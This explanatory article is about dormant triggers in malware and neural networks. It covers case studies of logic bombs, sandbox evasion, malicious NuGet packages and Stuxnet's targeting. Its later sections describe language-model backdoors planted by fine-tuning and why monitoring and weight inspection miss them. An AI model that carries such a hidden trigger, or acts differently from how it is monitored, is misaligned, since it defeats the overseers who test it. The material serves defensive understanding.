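# Dormant and narrowly targeted triggers in malicious software and neural networks

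## What a dormant trigger is and what monitoring can see of it

A dormant trigger is a condition that activates hidden, harmful behaviour in a computer system. Until the condition holds, the system works normally and its users see nothing wrong. The condition may be a date, a feature of one particular machine, or a message that only the attacker knows how to send. Virus writers used to pick Friday the 13th or April Fool's Day. Makers of espionage and sabotage tools later tied their programs to single targets, and in recent years researchers have trained neural networks to misbehave only when a rare cue appears in the input. Dormant triggers make it hard to check whether a system is safe by running it and watching, which is the most natural method, because a run in which the condition does not hold looks like a run of a harmless system.

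### The parts of a triggered program

Security analysts describe such code by its parts. The *trigger* is the condition that must hold before the hidden behaviour runs. The *payload* is the harmful behaviour that the trigger releases, such as deleting files or sending a user's passwords to an attacker. The *carrier* is whatever installs the malicious software (malware), spreads it and keeps it running. Malware is *dormant* while it is present in a system but its payload is not running. An *implant* is malware that an attacker leaves in a system for later use. A *logic bomb* is a payload that someone hides in otherwise working software and ties to a condition such as a date. Under the definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a logic bomb must be inserted on purpose, which excludes accidental bugs that appear only on certain dates, such as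 the last day of a leap year.

A dormant trigger can be as small as one comparison. Suppose a payroll program reads the date from the computer's clock each time it starts and compares it with a date stored in its code. Before the stored date, it calculates salaries as usual, but from that date on, it first erases the salary records. Until then, it runs differently from a harmless version only in reading the clock once and making one comparison. Both operations take well under a microsecond, and payroll programs have legitimate reasons to do them. The check changes no files, sends no messages and leaves the salaries correct.

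A payload can be hard to see even after it fires. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that asks a server for the shortest route until a fixed date and for a long one afterwards. Before and after the date, the app reads the phone's location, contacts the same server and draws a route on the screen, so an observer who logged files, permissions and network connections could not tell the two periods apart. Only someone who already knew the shortest route would notice the change.

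Monitoring may detect the carrier while the payload is dormant, because the carrier usually keeps running. Van Oorschot's textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network) as a loop that spreads, tests the trigger condition, runs the payload if the condition holds, and repeats. The worm therefore spreads on every pass, even if the payload never runs. The book gives the Morris worm of 1988 as an example of how noticeable a carrier can be by itself. It had no malicious payload, but it directly infected about 10% of the devices then on the Internet, overloaded networks with its traffic, and crashed machines by using up their resources. Carriers also leave smaller traces. A virus that attaches itself to a program file normally makes the file longer, and anti-virus tools have checked for this. The CIH virus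 of 1998 evaded that check by writing itself into unused gaps inside the file.

Attackers who want to stay for years therefore work on the carrier as much as on the payload. *Malware and Attack Technologies* (Lee, 2021), a survey for the UK-backed Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, describes botnets, which are large networks of hijacked computers, as quite noisy. It contrasts them with malware aimed at one organisation, which may send out stolen data in small pieces and only while the server is already sending legitimate traffic.

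Several well-known implants were still discovered through the carrier, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. This is not a reliable way to find implants, because some attackers don't need a carrier. An employee who adds a date comparison to the payroll program doesn't need one, because the company itself installs the program, copies it to new machines and keeps it running.

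### Running, watching and reading

Runtime monitoring means watching what a running system does, including the files it opens, the traffic it sends, its speed and its outputs. It can catch a carrier at any time and a payload at the moment it fires, by which point the salary records may be gone. Lee notes that a log of every machine instruction covers everything but is too large to analyse efficiently, so tools commonly record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. Comparing two numbers requires no system call, so a system-call log of the payroll program shows, at most, that it read the clock.

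A sandbox is an isolated machine on which an analyst runs a suspect program and watches it. In *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*, Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues used a sandbox called Anubis, which emulates a whole computer and logs the security-relevant calls that a sample makes. They apply rules to the log to infer behaviour. For example, they count outgoing mail traffic as spam, since no human is at the emulated computer to write an email. The method works well for behaviour that occurs during the run, but the run is short and shows only code that executes. They use "dormant functionality" for everything in a sample that the analysis did not see running, so whether functionality counts as dormant depends on the run as well as the program. A botnet program may scan for victims, send spam or do nothing on a given day, depending on whether its operator's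 server is up and which command the server is sending.

Attackers exploit the short run time of automated analysis and its use of artificial machines. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1678 Delay Execution* entry describes malware that repeats pointless commands in a loop until an automated analysis may have run out of time. Lee reports that a very large percentage of modern malware looks for signs of an emulated or virtual computer and withholds its malicious actions when it finds them. Analysts can instead run the malware on real hardware, which is very hard to tell from a victim's machine, but there they can typically log only disk and network activity.

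Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. It is the main way to inspect the internals of software instead of judging it by its behaviour. It does not need the trigger condition to hold, so it can in principle find the comparison and the payload while both are dormant. In practice, malware authors routinely pack their code, compressing and encrypting it so that the real instructions appear only in memory at run time. Even when the instructions are visible, an automatic tool has to know what to look for, and most look for suspicious actions. The navigation app has none, because it needs no unusual permission and is supposed to send locations over the network.

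Finding the comparison does not show that a program is malicious, because harmless programs also contain narrow conditions, such as one that triggers a birthday greeting. *Difuzer* (2021), which studies Android apps, therefore distinguishes hidden sensitive operations, which are any sensitive actions behind a trigger, from logic bombs, which are hidden sensitive operations that are both suspicious and malicious. Judging whether the behaviour is malicious is the hard part, and *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) attributes this difficulty to the lack of a formal definition of malware.

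There is also a theoretical limit on detection. Van Oorschot gives the standard proof that no program can correctly identify every virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, quits if the answer is "virus", and infects another target if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The program in the proof itself has a trigger, which is the answer "not a virus". Detectors can still catch many viruses, and a person with time and unpacked code can usually recognise a date comparison as a trigger.

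### Date, machine and message

How an analyst might set off a payload on purpose depends on what the trigger tests. *Classification According to Payload*, a book chapter on computer viruses, calls the number of events that can serve as triggers endless. It lists the date, a file's name, the system's default language and IP address, and the name of a website the user visits. Most of the triggers described below test for a date or delay, a feature of the machine or current task, or a secret message.

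Date triggers are the oldest kind and the easiest to understand. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007) cite the MyDoom worm, which flooded its targets with traffic on particular days, and give their own example of a program that attacks a website at 10:06 on 9 November. Disgruntled insiders and people who publish booby-trapped code packages have also used dates. Date triggers are easier to expose than other kinds because an analyst can change a test machine's clock, but the result depends on how the program compares dates. If the payload runs on any day after the stored date, as in the navigation app, one run with the clock set far ahead will release it. The program in Brumley and colleagues' example attacks only when the month, day, hour and minute all match, so the same change would almost certainly not trigger it.

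A trigger that tests the machine restricts the payload to particular victims. In an example from *TriggerZoo* (2022), a dataset of Android apps with planted logic bombs, the app takes a picture and sends it away only if the phone's network is Russian and the phone has at least two cameras. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit maintains, lists other things attackers check, including shared network folder names, attached devices and IP addresses. ShrinkLocker, one of its many cases, quits if the victim's network domain does not match the intended one. A trigger can also test what the user is doing instead of the machine. Brumley and colleagues mention keyloggers that record keystrokes only while the title of the open window contains a certain word.

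MITRE separates these checks from sandbox evasion. Malware that evades sandboxes stops if it finds signs of an analyst, while malware with a guardrail runs only if it finds signs of its target. Making a sandbox more realistic therefore defeats evasion but not guardrails, because the sandbox still lacks the signs of the target. MITRE advises against trying to block guardrails because they may protect machines the attacker never meant to hit.

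Some attackers encrypt the malware's payload with an environment key, which the malware computes from features of the target machine and does not store. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* page describes a payload that stays encrypted until the malware computes the key from the right values. An analyst who reads the code can learn which features go into the key, but not the required values or the contents of the payload.

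A secret message lets the attacker choose when the malicious behavior starts. RCSAndroid, a surveillance tool that the company HackingTeam sold to governments, could capture screenshots and live voice calls. Fratantonio and colleagues report that it did neither at start-up, but first waited for text messages from particular senders containing particular commands. The message can be a single word. According to MITRE, a program called Small Sieve works properly only if someone starts it with the word "Platypus" on the command line.

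### The trigger space

The trigger space is the set of conditions a defender would have to try to be sure of setting off the payload. Whether testing can work depends more on the size of this space than on how sophisticated the payload is.

Suppose the defender runs the program many times under varying conditions, and each run independently has probability p of setting off the payload. The probability that N runs all miss it is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. If p is one in a million, the chance that 10,000 runs all miss is about 99%. The defender needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

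The same formula gives an upper limit on p, the rate at which the payload fires, after N clean runs. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than that, N clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the payload fires in fewer than about three runs in 10,000. A payload that fires once in a million runs is well below that limit, but it would fire about a hundred times a day in a product used a hundred million times a day.

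Even this limit applies only to runs under the conditions the defender tested, because p depends on those conditions as well as on the program. If the payroll program's stored date lies next year and the testers leave the clock alone, p is exactly zero, and ten billion clean runs give no information about next year. If they think to set the clock ten years ahead, p is one and a single run is enough to set off the trigger.

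Where the trigger is a single exact value and the defender does know which input to vary, the size of the space gives the odds directly:

| What the trigger must match | Values to try | Chance that 10,000 different guesses include it |
|---|---|---|
| One day in ten years | about 3,650 | certain |
| One minute in a year | about 526,000 | about 2% |
| One IP address (32-bit) | about 4.3 billion | about 1 in 430,000 |
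| One phrase of nine tokens, vocabulary of 128,000 | about 9 × 10^45 | about 1 in 10^42 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a language model reads text, and the last row is 128,000 to the ninth power. A defender who tried a billion phrases a second would need about 3 × 10^29 years to try them all, whereas a tester can try every date in a ten-year period in an afternoon. Combining conditions multiplies the number of cases, so a day in ten years together with one of 200 countries already makes 730,000. A defender who does not know whether to vary the date, the country or the wording has to search all of these spaces at once.

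When a program's code can be read, guessing is a poor way to find its trigger. Brumley and colleagues call trying random values hopelessly inefficient. Their tool instead follows the program's comparisons and solves for the input that satisfies them, which in their example is 10:06 on 9 November. Because the code contains the right value, it makes little difference whether there are half a million possible values or half a trillion. The number of possible values matters again when the code contains no readable value, as with an environment key or, to a greater degree, a neural network.

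### Why a network has no line to read

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the network. Each input passes through a series of layers that multiply and add numbers, and the intermediate results for that input are the network's *activations*. Training starts from more or less random weights and changes them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to a set of examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it, for instance, to turn a general language model into a polite assistant.

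Fine-tuning can also give a network a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained it to show only when its input contains a particular cue. If some training examples pair a cue with bad outputs and the rest are ordinary, the weights shift to fit both, without anyone writing the condition down. The same program runs clean and backdoored networks, and for an input of a given length it does essentially the same arithmetic whether or not the cue is present. The reaction to the cue comes from many weights acting together, and those weights also take part in ordinary work, so no single one of the billions of numbers in the file represents the condition "if the text contains this phrase".

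A network therefore has no counterpart even to the payroll program's one extra comparison. A backdoored network needs no carrier of its own, because its owners install and copy it themselves. Its speed, memory use and network traffic don't reveal the backdoor, so runtime monitoring can use only the outputs, which can be ordinary until the cue arrives. Whoever holds the weights can also read every one of them and record every activation, but unlike machine instructions, weights have no documented meaning. A network that has learned to react to a phrase may also react to similar phrases. This may help the defender, because the real trigger space would then be smaller than 9 × 10^45, though the arithmetic doesn't show by how much.

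## Code that waits for a date, in an insider's script and in public packages

A company's maintenance scripts are plain text that its engineers can read, unlike a neural network's weights. In October 2008, an engineer at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae scrolled past the apparent end of one such script and found a second script that would have wiped the company's servers three months later. An insider had written it, as with the date check in the imaginary payroll program, and the company's own systems had been starting it every morning.

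### The script at Fannie Mae

Rajendrasinh Makwana had worked for about three years as a contractor at Fannie Mae's site in Urbana, Maryland, as an engineer for Unix servers. He had root access, which means full control over them. The most detailed account of what he did is FBI agent Jessica Nye's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*, sworn in January 2009. It contains allegations rather than findings, and it calls the company "ABC". But a jury convicted Makwana in October 2010, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) gives the same dates, based on the trial evidence.

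Earlier in October 2008, Makwana had written a script that changed settings on the servers without his supervisor's permission. Nye says that Makwana did not write it maliciously. Fannie Mae let him go on writing scripts but no longer allowed him to put them on its servers. On 24 October, shortly after 1 p.m., it dismissed him and told him to hand in his badge and laptop by the end of the day. At 2:53 p.m. someone used his laptop and user ID to log in to a development server, a machine on which engineers prepare scripts, and created a hidden folder of files there. Makwana returned the laptop at about 4:45 p.m., but his account kept working until late that evening. BetaNews' *Fannie Mae dodges a contractor's logic bomb* (2009) cites a study by the firm Symark in which over 30% of companies took at least three days to close a dismissed employee's accounts.

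The script that would launch these files was on a production server. Every morning at 9:00, this server ran a routine script that checked the connections between Fannie Mae's servers and their shared storage. The new script was at the bottom of the same file, below about a page of blank lines, so anyone who read as far as the blank lines would think the file had ended. The server ran the added script along with the rest of the file, so the attack didn't need its own way to launch. According to Nye, the added script copied a file from the development server, and that file checked the date and did nothing more unless it was 31 January 2009.

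On 31 January the script would first have blocked all alerts from the monitoring system for 61 minutes, so that engineers would not hear of a fault anywhere on the network. It would then have disabled logins and cleared the logs, including the records of the session on 24 October. Anyone who tried to log in would have seen "Server Graveyard". Next it would have overwritten the data on every server with zeros, destroyed the backup software and switched the machines off so that staff could not turn them back on remotely. Finally it would have started again from a second server, in case the first had missed some machines. Nye puts the number of servers at about 4,000, and the U.S. Department of Justice at almost 5,000. Fannie Mae's engineers expected millions of dollars in damage and at least a week of reduced or halted operations.

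On 29 October a senior Unix engineer, whom Nye identifies only as SK, found the script. She says SK scrolled to the bottom of the file "only by chance", and the security writer Schneier (2009), in *Thwarting an Internal Hacker*, also attributed the discovery to "pure luck". BetaNews gives SK slightly more credit, reporting that he noticed the file continued past the end of the routine script. The malicious script had already run on four or five mornings. If SK had stopped reading at the blank lines, it would have run harmlessly on 98 mornings and destroyed the data on the 99th.

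The script left traces while it was dormant. The logs recorded the login of 24 October, and SK found it as soon as he looked. Fannie Mae's staff restored copies of the servers from 21 and 25 October, and the hidden folder was only in the later copy. If Nye has the order of steps right, there was also a small trace in the network traffic, because each morning a production server fetched a file that its routine check did not need. Any of these traces could have led someone to open the script, but they were weak signals in a company where engineers log in to development servers and move files all day, and they became useful as evidence only after SK had given his colleagues a reason to look.

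Nye reports that, about a week after the dismissal, staff had checked all 4,000 servers and all legitimate scripts twice for other hidden code. So a company can read all its own scripts in days when it has a reason to. Makwana was sentenced to 41 months in prison.

### Failures that looked like ordinary faults

Siemens hired David Tinley as a contractor in 2002 to build spreadsheets for power-generation projects at its site in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, according to The Hacker News (2019). He hid logic bombs in the spreadsheets, code that made them fail after a certain date. Siemens staff did not know why the spreadsheets had stopped working, and the company paid Tinley to repair them. He inserted the logic bombs from about 2014 to May 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019).

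Siemens found the hidden code when Tinley was out of town. SecurityWeek, citing the legal news service Law360, reports that the spreadsheets failed in May 2016 while he could not come in, and that he gave the staff the password that unlocked them. Until then, the staff could see each failure but not the code behind it. Tinley went to prison for six months and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, paid Siemens $42,000 in restitution.

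Runtime monitoring is supposed to catch a payload when it fires, but a visible failure helps a defender only if someone then asks whether it was deliberate. At Siemens, people repeatedly saw the payload's effect and reasonably took it for a bug, because custom spreadsheets do break and the man who had built them could always fix them.

Davis Lu, a software developer in Ohio, wrote code that was triggered by the disabling of his own user account rather than by a date. The Justice Department does not name his employer, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the local news site Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a power management company. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* describes several pieces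 of code. One started new tasks on a server without ending the old ones, until the server hung or crashed. Another, the kill switch, would lock out every user if Lu's account was no longer enabled in the company's Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts. Lu called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

The kill switch fired on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The same release says this happened when the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Both say he was employed there until October 2019, which fits leave better than dismissal. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

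Lu's other sabotage led investigators to his code. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced his arrest in 2021, it said that the company's servers had crashed on about 4 August 2019 and that the company had found unauthorised code on one of them while investigating the cause. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports that engineers traced the code to Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access, which also held the kill switch. If Lu had planted only the kill switch, the company would have had no crash to investigate before it fired. Even after the crash, the kill switch remained in place five weeks later.

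### Nine packages on NuGet

Makwana, Tinley and Lu each needed a job at the victim's company, but someone who publishes code doesn't, because the victims install it themselves. NuGet is a public registry from which developers who use .NET, Microsoft's software platform, download packages of code. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious NuGet packages published in 2023 and 2024 under the alias shanhai666. They had been downloaded 9,488 times, but the number of victims may be much smaller, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

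*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025), a report from Socket, estimates that 99% of the code in the packages does what their descriptions promise, such as fetching database records one page at a time or inserting many records at once. The payload takes up about 20 lines among thousands. The publisher also released three harmless packages, so a developer who looked up the author would have found some legitimate work.

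The database packages add a function through which an application's queries pass. On each query, the function compares the computer's clock with a stored date. Before that date, it only passes the query on. After that date, it has a 20% chance on each query of ending the whole application immediately, with no warning and no entry in the error log. The stored date is 8 August 2027 in one package for Microsoft's SQL Server database, and 29 November 2028 in another for SQL Server and in the packages for two other database systems, PostgreSQL and SQLite. As of October 2026, neither date has arrived.

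After the date, the chance that n queries cause at least one crash is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 67% for five queries, 89% for ten and about 99% for twenty. A tester could expose the fault with a few seconds of ordinary use. The code Pandya prints crashes slightly less often, on about 19.2% of queries, because .NET's random function never returns the top of its range. With that code, twenty queries cause a crash 98.6% of the time.

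Before the date, as with the payroll program, no number of queries will cause a crash. An application that installed the first SQL Server package on 1 January 2025 and ran 100 queries a minute would complete about 137 million queries without a fault by 8 August 2027. The 3/N rule would then give an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 45 million, which would be correct for the days on which those queries ran. After the date, the application would crash on average at the fifth query, after three seconds.

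Pandya argues that the 20% chance makes the attack look like random crashes or hardware faults. This is doubtful for busy systems, because he estimates that an online shop would fail after about three seconds and a financial platform in less than one. Crashes that fast would not look like bad luck, and every busy user of the package would have them on the same day. The owner of a small application might well blame the machine, though, because a program that makes one query an hour would run for about five hours between crashes.

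His other, stronger argument is that by 2027 or 2028 many of the developers who installed the packages will have changed projects or employers. An engineer investigating a sudden fault usually looks first for recent changes, but nothing will have changed except the date. The package responsible may have been in place for three years or more.

### Sharp7Extend

One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, begins its sabotage with almost no delay. It borrows its name from Sharp7, a legitimate library that .NET programs use to communicate with Siemens S7 controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. The package contains a full, unmodified copy of Sharp7 together with two kinds of sabotage. The first has a 20% chance of ending the application each time it connects to a controller. These crashes begin as soon as someone uses the package and stop on 6 June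 2028.

The second kind starts 30 to 90 minutes after the program does. From then on, according to Pandya, about 80% of the commands that write a value to the controller fail, while the program receives a report of success. A motor may never get its command to stop, and the operator's screen will show no error. The package first tries to read an encrypted start date from a settings file, but it ships without that setting, so it always uses the short delay.

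A quick trial or a sandbox run of a few minutes would end before that delay did, and so would miss the lost writes. The crashes can start on the day of installation, when twenty connections would cause at least one about 99% of the time. Pandya nevertheless says that developers who test the package find that it works exactly as expected. Both can be true if the developers use only the functions of the original library, because the crash code is in an added function that runs only when a program calls it.

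The lost writes produce no errors, so a monitor that only counted errors would miss them. To catch them, a tester would have to read each value back from the controller and compare it with the one the program sent. After the delay, one such comparison has an 80% chance of exposing the sabotage, and three have about a 99% chance.

Socket's post contains little about how the company found the packages. According to a picture caption, its AI code scanner flagged Sharp7Extend for containing malicious code and imitating another library's name. Pandya does not say whether the scanner also flagged the other eight or analysts found them through the shared alias. He reports no complaint from a user who had traced crashes to any of the packages, although Sharp7Extend had been on the registry for at least ten months. Socket sells the scanner, so its post is also an advertisement, but the printed code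 confirms the claims about what the packages do.

The packages also had warning signs outside their code. They listed different author names although they came from one account, and their signature files, which should prove where a package comes from, were malformed. A registry could check for both signs without understanding the code, though neither would have revealed what the packages would do or when.

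### Moving the clock forward

A tester can find a payload of this kind without reading the code, by making the same clock change that would set off the navigation app's payload. The database packages take the time from the computer they run on and can fire at any moment after the stored date. On a test machine with its clock set to 2030, twenty queries would cause a crash about 99% of the time, and fifty would fail to cause one only about once in 70,000 attempts. The tester would not need to know the stored date, as long as it was earlier than 2030.

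The same trick would probably have worked at Siemens. Staff could have copied a working spreadsheet to a computer with its clock set some years ahead. If the copy failed while the original kept working, they would have known that the fault depended on the date, without needing the password or Tinley's help.

Other date triggers need more careful testing. The crashes in Sharp7Extend end in June 2028, so a tester who set the clock to 2030 would miss them unless they also ran the package at today's date. The package's lost writes depend on the time since the program started, so the tester would have to wait 90 minutes or move the clock forward while the program was running.

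The Fannie Mae script was set to trigger on only one day. A tester who set the clock ahead to 2010 would have missed it, and trying every date in turn would have taken 365 runs for each year. The date check and the destructive files were on the development server, so a tester who isolated a production server would have seen at most a failed attempt to copy a file. On a machine still connected to the network, a successful test would have wiped the company's real servers. A safe and complete test would have required isolated copies of both machines.

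| Code | When it fires | Test that would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae script | on 31 January 2009 only | every day in turn, on isolated copies of both servers |
| Siemens spreadsheets | after a set date | any later date |
| NuGet database packages | after 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028 | any later date and about 20 queries |
| Sharp7Extend, crashes | until 6 June 2028 | today's date and about 20 connections |
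| Sharp7Extend, lost writes | 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts | a run of over 90 minutes that reads values back |
| Eaton kill switch | when Lu's account is disabled | disabling that account; the clock has no effect |

Moving the clock also disrupts harmless software. The certificates that secure network connections expire, licences run out, and many login systems reject a computer whose clock doesn't match theirs. A tester who sets a machine to 2030 may see many failures unrelated to sabotage, and some may stop the program before it sends its first query. A program can also get the time from an Internet server instead of its own computer, in which case the tester has to fake the server's response too.

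These are nuisances, and a company that already runs automatic tests on its software could easily add a run with a later date. The published accounts of the four cases include no example of this. Pandya advises companies to scan new packages for date checks and for commands that end a program, but does not suggest changing the clock. Reading code in this way reveals the trigger date, and software can do part of the work by searching for date comparisons. Changing the clock requires no understanding of the code, though, and it works on a locked spreadsheet.

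Researchers have trained some language models to react to a year in the text. A tester can check these models by typing a different year, without changing the clock.

### A trigger tied to one account

Lu's kill switch would cause a lockout once someone disabled his account in a directory, regardless of the date. If the company had set a test machine's clock to 2030, the code would still have done nothing, because his account would still have been enabled. The company could therefore have passed a thorough clock test and had the same outage on 9 September.

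To trigger the payload deliberately, a tester would have had to disable Lu's account and check whether other people could still log in. Nobody had a reason to do that on the real network before he left, and disabling his account on the day he left set off the payload for real. A tester could disable accounts one at a time on an isolated copy of the network, but at ten minutes each, 5,000 accounts would take about 35 days of continuous work.

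A quicker test would be to disable every employee's account except one and check whether that one still worked, which would take a single run. This would also break any legitimate program that someone had set up under their own name, so the tester would again have to separate sabotage from side effects. Alternatively, the tester could test only the accounts of people able to plant such code. At Fannie Mae, between ten and twenty employees and contractors had access to the server with the hidden script, few enough to test in an afternoon.

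Anyone who already suspected that the code depended on a person's account would have had few triggers to test. But the company had no reason to suspect this, and Lu could instead have tied the code to his place on the payroll or his membership of a project team, each of which requires a different test. Testing with the date moved forward would catch a similar trigger, code that fires if its author has not logged in for 30 days, because the last login would look old.

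The kill switch at Eaton was on a server that only Lu could access, so even the right test could have missed it if colleagues had left that server out of a test copy of the network. With access to the server, they would hardly have needed a test, because the code's name abbreviated the condition it checked.

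## Stuxnet and the plant configuration it looked for

Stuxnet is a worm that a small Belarusian anti-virus company discovered in June 2010. It spread between Windows computers, but its payload ran only on industrial equipment with a particular configuration, which analysts later linked to the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Elsewhere it copied itself and did little else. Like the trigger of Lu's kill switch, Stuxnet's trigger was readable in its code, but it consisted of a few numbers that the first people to read them did not understand.

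### From a Windows computer to the machinery

Stuxnet targeted Siemens S7 controllers, the same family that the NuGet package Sharp7Extend sabotages. These programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read inputs, such as the pressure in a pipe, and set outputs, such as the signal that opens a valve. An engineer writes the controller's program on a Windows computer, using Siemens software called Step 7, and copies it to the controller over a cable. The controller then runs the program even when the computer is disconnected.

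A program for an S7 controller consists of blocks. The main block runs in a loop. Another block runs every tenth of a second and holds the code that needs to react quickly. Configuration blocks describe the controller's hardware and the devices on its network, and contain no instructions.

Stuxnet's Windows component spread the worm and delivered its code to the controllers. The final version of the security company Symantec's dossier on Stuxnet (February 2011) lists the ways it spread, including USB drives, shared network folders, the Windows print service and Step 7 project files. Some of these relied on flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the library file that the software uses to communicate with controllers. The replacement passed 93 of the library's 109 functions on to the original file and intercepted the other 16, including those that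 read, write and list blocks. Stuxnet could therefore put its own blocks on a controller and hide them. An engineer who listed the blocks would not see the new ones, and one who opened the main block would get a clean copy.

### The fingerprint

Every 15 minutes, Stuxnet checked whether to infect a connected controller. It first checked that the model was an S7-315-2. It then searched the configuration blocks for a marker showing that the controller had a CP 342-5, a card that connects it to Profibus, a standard network for industrial devices. If it found the marker, Stuxnet counted how often the hexadecimal numbers 7050 and 9500 occurred in the configuration.

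These are identification numbers that the organisation behind the Profibus standard assigns to each type of device. According to Symantec, 9500 belongs to frequency converters from the Finnish company Vacon, and 7050 to what appears to be a frequency converter from Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran. A frequency converter is a power supply that sets the speed of a motor, which turns faster as the output frequency rises.

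The controller passed if the two numbers together occurred often enough, but the analysts' accounts of the minimum differ slightly. O Murchu (2010), in *Stuxnet*, a set of slides for a conference that September, gives it as more than 33. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* gives it as 33 or more in both the November 2010 version and the final version. The dossier is more likely to be right, because the final version keeps this wording in a passage that was otherwise revised, and also explains it there as "at least 33" converters. The difference could have affected few plants. The attack code expects 31 converters on each Profibus network, so a plant that filled its networks would have 31, 62, 93 and so on, and only the plant with 31 would fail under either wording.

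Stuxnet then chose between two versions of the payload, one for plants with more Vacon converters and one for plants with more Fararo Paya converters. The two versions work the same way, but each make of converter needs different commands.

The last condition was the converters' output frequency. Once on the controller, the code read the frequencies the converters reported and checked that they were between 807 and 1,210 Hz. Few industrial processes run motors that fast. Symantec noted in November 2010 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of efficient converters that go above 600 Hz, because enrichment plants can use them.

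### Thirteen days of waiting for fifteen minutes of sabotage

After detecting the right speeds, the controller waited before attacking. Each minute it added the number of matching reports, up to 60, to a counter that started at 1,187,136, and it moved to the next stage when the counter reached 2,299,104. At 60 reports a minute, this took just under 13 days. The counter restarted at zero after each attack, so later waits took about 27 days at that rate. The code could handle six networks of 31 converters, 186 in all, so in a full plant about a third of the converters were enough to raise the counter at its maximum rate.

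With the Vacon converters, the cycle went as follows:

| Phase | Length | What the controller did |
|---|---|---|
| First wait | about 13 days | counted reports of normal speeds |
| Pause | 2 hours | nothing further |
| First attack | 15 minutes | set the converters to 1,410 Hz |
| Second wait | about 27 days | counted reports of normal speeds |
| Pause | 2 hours | nothing further |
| Second attack | 50 minutes | set the converters to 2 Hz, then to 1,064 Hz |

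After the second attack, the controller waited another 27 days, returned to 1,410 Hz, and kept alternating between the two attacks. The high speed is about a sixth above the top of the expected range, 2 Hz is close to a standstill, and 1,064 Hz is an ordinary speed. The attacks lasted a total of 65 minutes in every 53 days or so. An engineer who measured a motor's speed at random moments would catch an attack about once in 1,200 attempts.

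During an attack the controller suspended its normal program, including the block that runs every tenth of a second. Symantec's analysts assume that this block would have shut the plant down safely in an emergency. If so, operators could not have stopped the machinery properly. Their screens would also have shown normal frequencies, because Stuxnet had recorded these beforehand and its replacement library supplied them to WinCC, the Siemens program that displays the state of a plant.

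When one S7-315 finished its wait, the Windows part of Stuxnet set a flag on the others connected to the same computer, so they all attacked at almost the same time.

### Closed valves and a 21-second recording

Stuxnet also contained code for a larger controller, the S7-417. This code did not work in the versions from 2009 and 2010, but an earlier version has a complete copy. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes how the code would have attacked the gas supply of a uranium enrichment plant.

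A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, which partly separates the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so enrichment plants connect many of them into a cascade, in which the gas passes through a series of stages. A cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

Stuxnet 0.5 recognised its target by the names engineers had given their equipment. A Step 7 project contains a label for each valve and sensor. Symantec gives the example PV-A21-8-160, a valve for centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. Stuxnet 0.5 accepted only modules A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades each. One accepted label format gives a stage and a position within it, and the code checked these against the number of centrifuges in each stage. The stages grow from two centrifuges at one end to 24 in the tenth stage, where the gas enters,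 and shrink to four at the other end. The code then rated the cascades and chose the best six.

Stuxnet waited about 30 days for the plant to settle into steady operation. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had to have opened in the previous two days, and most of the pressures had to be in the expected range.

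The controller then recorded all its inputs once a second for 21 seconds and began to replay the recording. During the replay, the code closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade but left those of the tenth stage open, so gas kept flowing in. It waited up to about two hours for the pressure to rise. It then opened most of the auxiliary valves, spent about seven minutes blocking every attempt to change a setting, and went back to waiting. McDonald and colleagues say the code was designed for the pressure to reach five times its normal level, at which the gas could turn solid and seriously damage the plant.

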